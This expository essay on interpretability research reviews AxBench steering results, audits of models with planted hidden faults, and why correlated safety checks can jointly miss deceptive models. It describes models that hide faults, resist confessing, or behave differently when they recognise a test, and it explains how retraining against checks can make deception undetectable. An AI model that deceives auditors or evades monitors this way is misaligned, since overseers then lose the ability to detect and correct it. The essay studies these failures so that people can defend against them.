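Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering two sizes of Gemma 2. They drew up lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

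3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with no points on any one of the three scores 0, so a method gains nothing by making the model write incoherently about bridges. In a separate task, the methods had to detect whether a text contained the concept.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in plain language | 0.929 | 0.894 |
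| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one pattern for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average difference in activity between texts with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder pattern with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Telling the model what to do worked best by a wide margin, though *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that developers trained these models to follow instructions. Autoencoders did badly at both tasks and were much worse at detecting concepts than a method that only counts words.

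Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but were almost useless for steering the model. A pattern can therefore reliably indicate that a concept is present even if the model doesn't use that pattern to write about the concept. The bank's engineers might be able to read an applicant's birthplace from a pattern in the network's activity, yet find that suppressing that pattern doesn't change her score.

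Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly caused the autoencoders' poor results. The labels came from an automatic procedure that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by labelling patterns differently. They looked for patterns that were active in posts with a particular tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic. They steered with the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, the autoencoder patterns then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though still below plain instructions.

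Some of this improvement came from easier concepts. A tag like "baseball" is simpler than many automatic labels, and plain instructions also scored higher with the new labels. But on the score for including the concept, most of the gap between steering and instructions disappeared, which suggests that the better-labelled patterns cause what their labels describe. The researchers used only the best matches, so the result doesn't show that a typical pattern would work as well.

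Steering also has side effects. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions, whatever the method. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and recommend it for research rather than products.

People can often change what a model does with plain instructions, without an explanation of how it works. Changing behaviour by altering a model's internals matters most when instructions don't work. For example, a model told that it isn't being tested may still behave as if it were.

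### Why a clean audit is weak evidence

Developers already use interpretability for questions that they can't answer in other ways. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic did this in the system cards (safety reports published with new models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026. It looked inside the models for awareness of being tested, reasoning about their graders, and negative emotions that the models had not put into words. Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, and Anthropic presented most of its examples with warnings about the tools' reliability.

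The warnings are appropriate, since similar tools added nothing when Karvonen and colleagues could check the answers. A worrying sign inside a model can still be a good reason to investigate, but finding none is a poor reason to stop investigating.

Judging by the success rates in *AuditBench*, passing an audit is poor evidence that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, that an audit finds 58% of the faults, as the best tool in that study did, and that somebody checks every suspicion, so there are no false alarms. The audit catches 58 models and passes 942, of which 42 are faulty. A model that passes has a 4.5% chance of being faulty, down from 10% before the audit. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22%. At that rate, a model that passes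 would still have an 8% chance of being faulty. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of their models most resemble the ones that auditors will face.

Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability alone will not reliably show that a model is free of deception. If researchers understand only part of a network and find no deception there, the rest may still contain some. They can rule out a fault if they can test every input, as with the network that adds. They can also rule it out if the model's design makes it impossible, as the limits built into the additive credit model do for some faults. Neither is possible for today's language models.

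### When several checks add up

The usual reply is that several imperfect checks can be reliable together, so no single check has to be. If independent checks each miss 20% of deceptive models, two checks together will miss only 4%, and three will miss less than 1%.

The word "independent" matters a great deal here. If each of two checks misses a share m of deceptive models, the share that both miss is

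m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.2:

| Correlation between misses | Deceptive models that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

With a correlation of 1, the second check is useless, because it fails on exactly the same models.

Checks that look different can fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests may pass every behavioural test. A probe trained on open admissions of lying will miss subtler lies, and so will test questions written with those admissions in mind. In *AuditBench*, every tool depended on the same investigator, which could overlook the same clue each time. Nearly all the tools also failed on the hardest models, where 9 of the 12 did worse than chat alone and none did more than 2.1 percentage points better.

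The same study contains an example of checks that fail on different faults. Petri is a program that puts a model through many risky scenarios. The investigator did slightly worse overall when it had Petri's reports, but it found different things:

| Hidden behaviour | Found by chatting | Found with Petri's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 attempts | 41 of 64 attempts |
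| Withholding information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 attempts | 37 of 64 attempts |

An auditor who has already tried chatting would do better to use Petri next than to chat again. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a second attempt at chatting would raise the chance of finding the first behaviour from 27% to 46%, while an attempt with Petri would raise it to 74%.

Checks can also lose their independence over time. Suppose a developer retrains a model whenever a check flags deception, and stops when none does. This may remove the deception or leave a model whose deception none of the checks can detect. The training against confessing in *AuditBench* shows that training can make a behaviour harder to find without removing it. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only at the end.

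So the reply holds if the checks fail for different reasons and the developer hasn't trained the model to pass them. Developers can partly test this by running all their checks on the same models with planted faults and counting how many faults all of them miss, instead of multiplying the separate miss rates. But tools that work on planted faults may not work on natural ones, as Karvonen and colleagues found. The checks could fail together much more often on deception that arose by itself than on planted deception.
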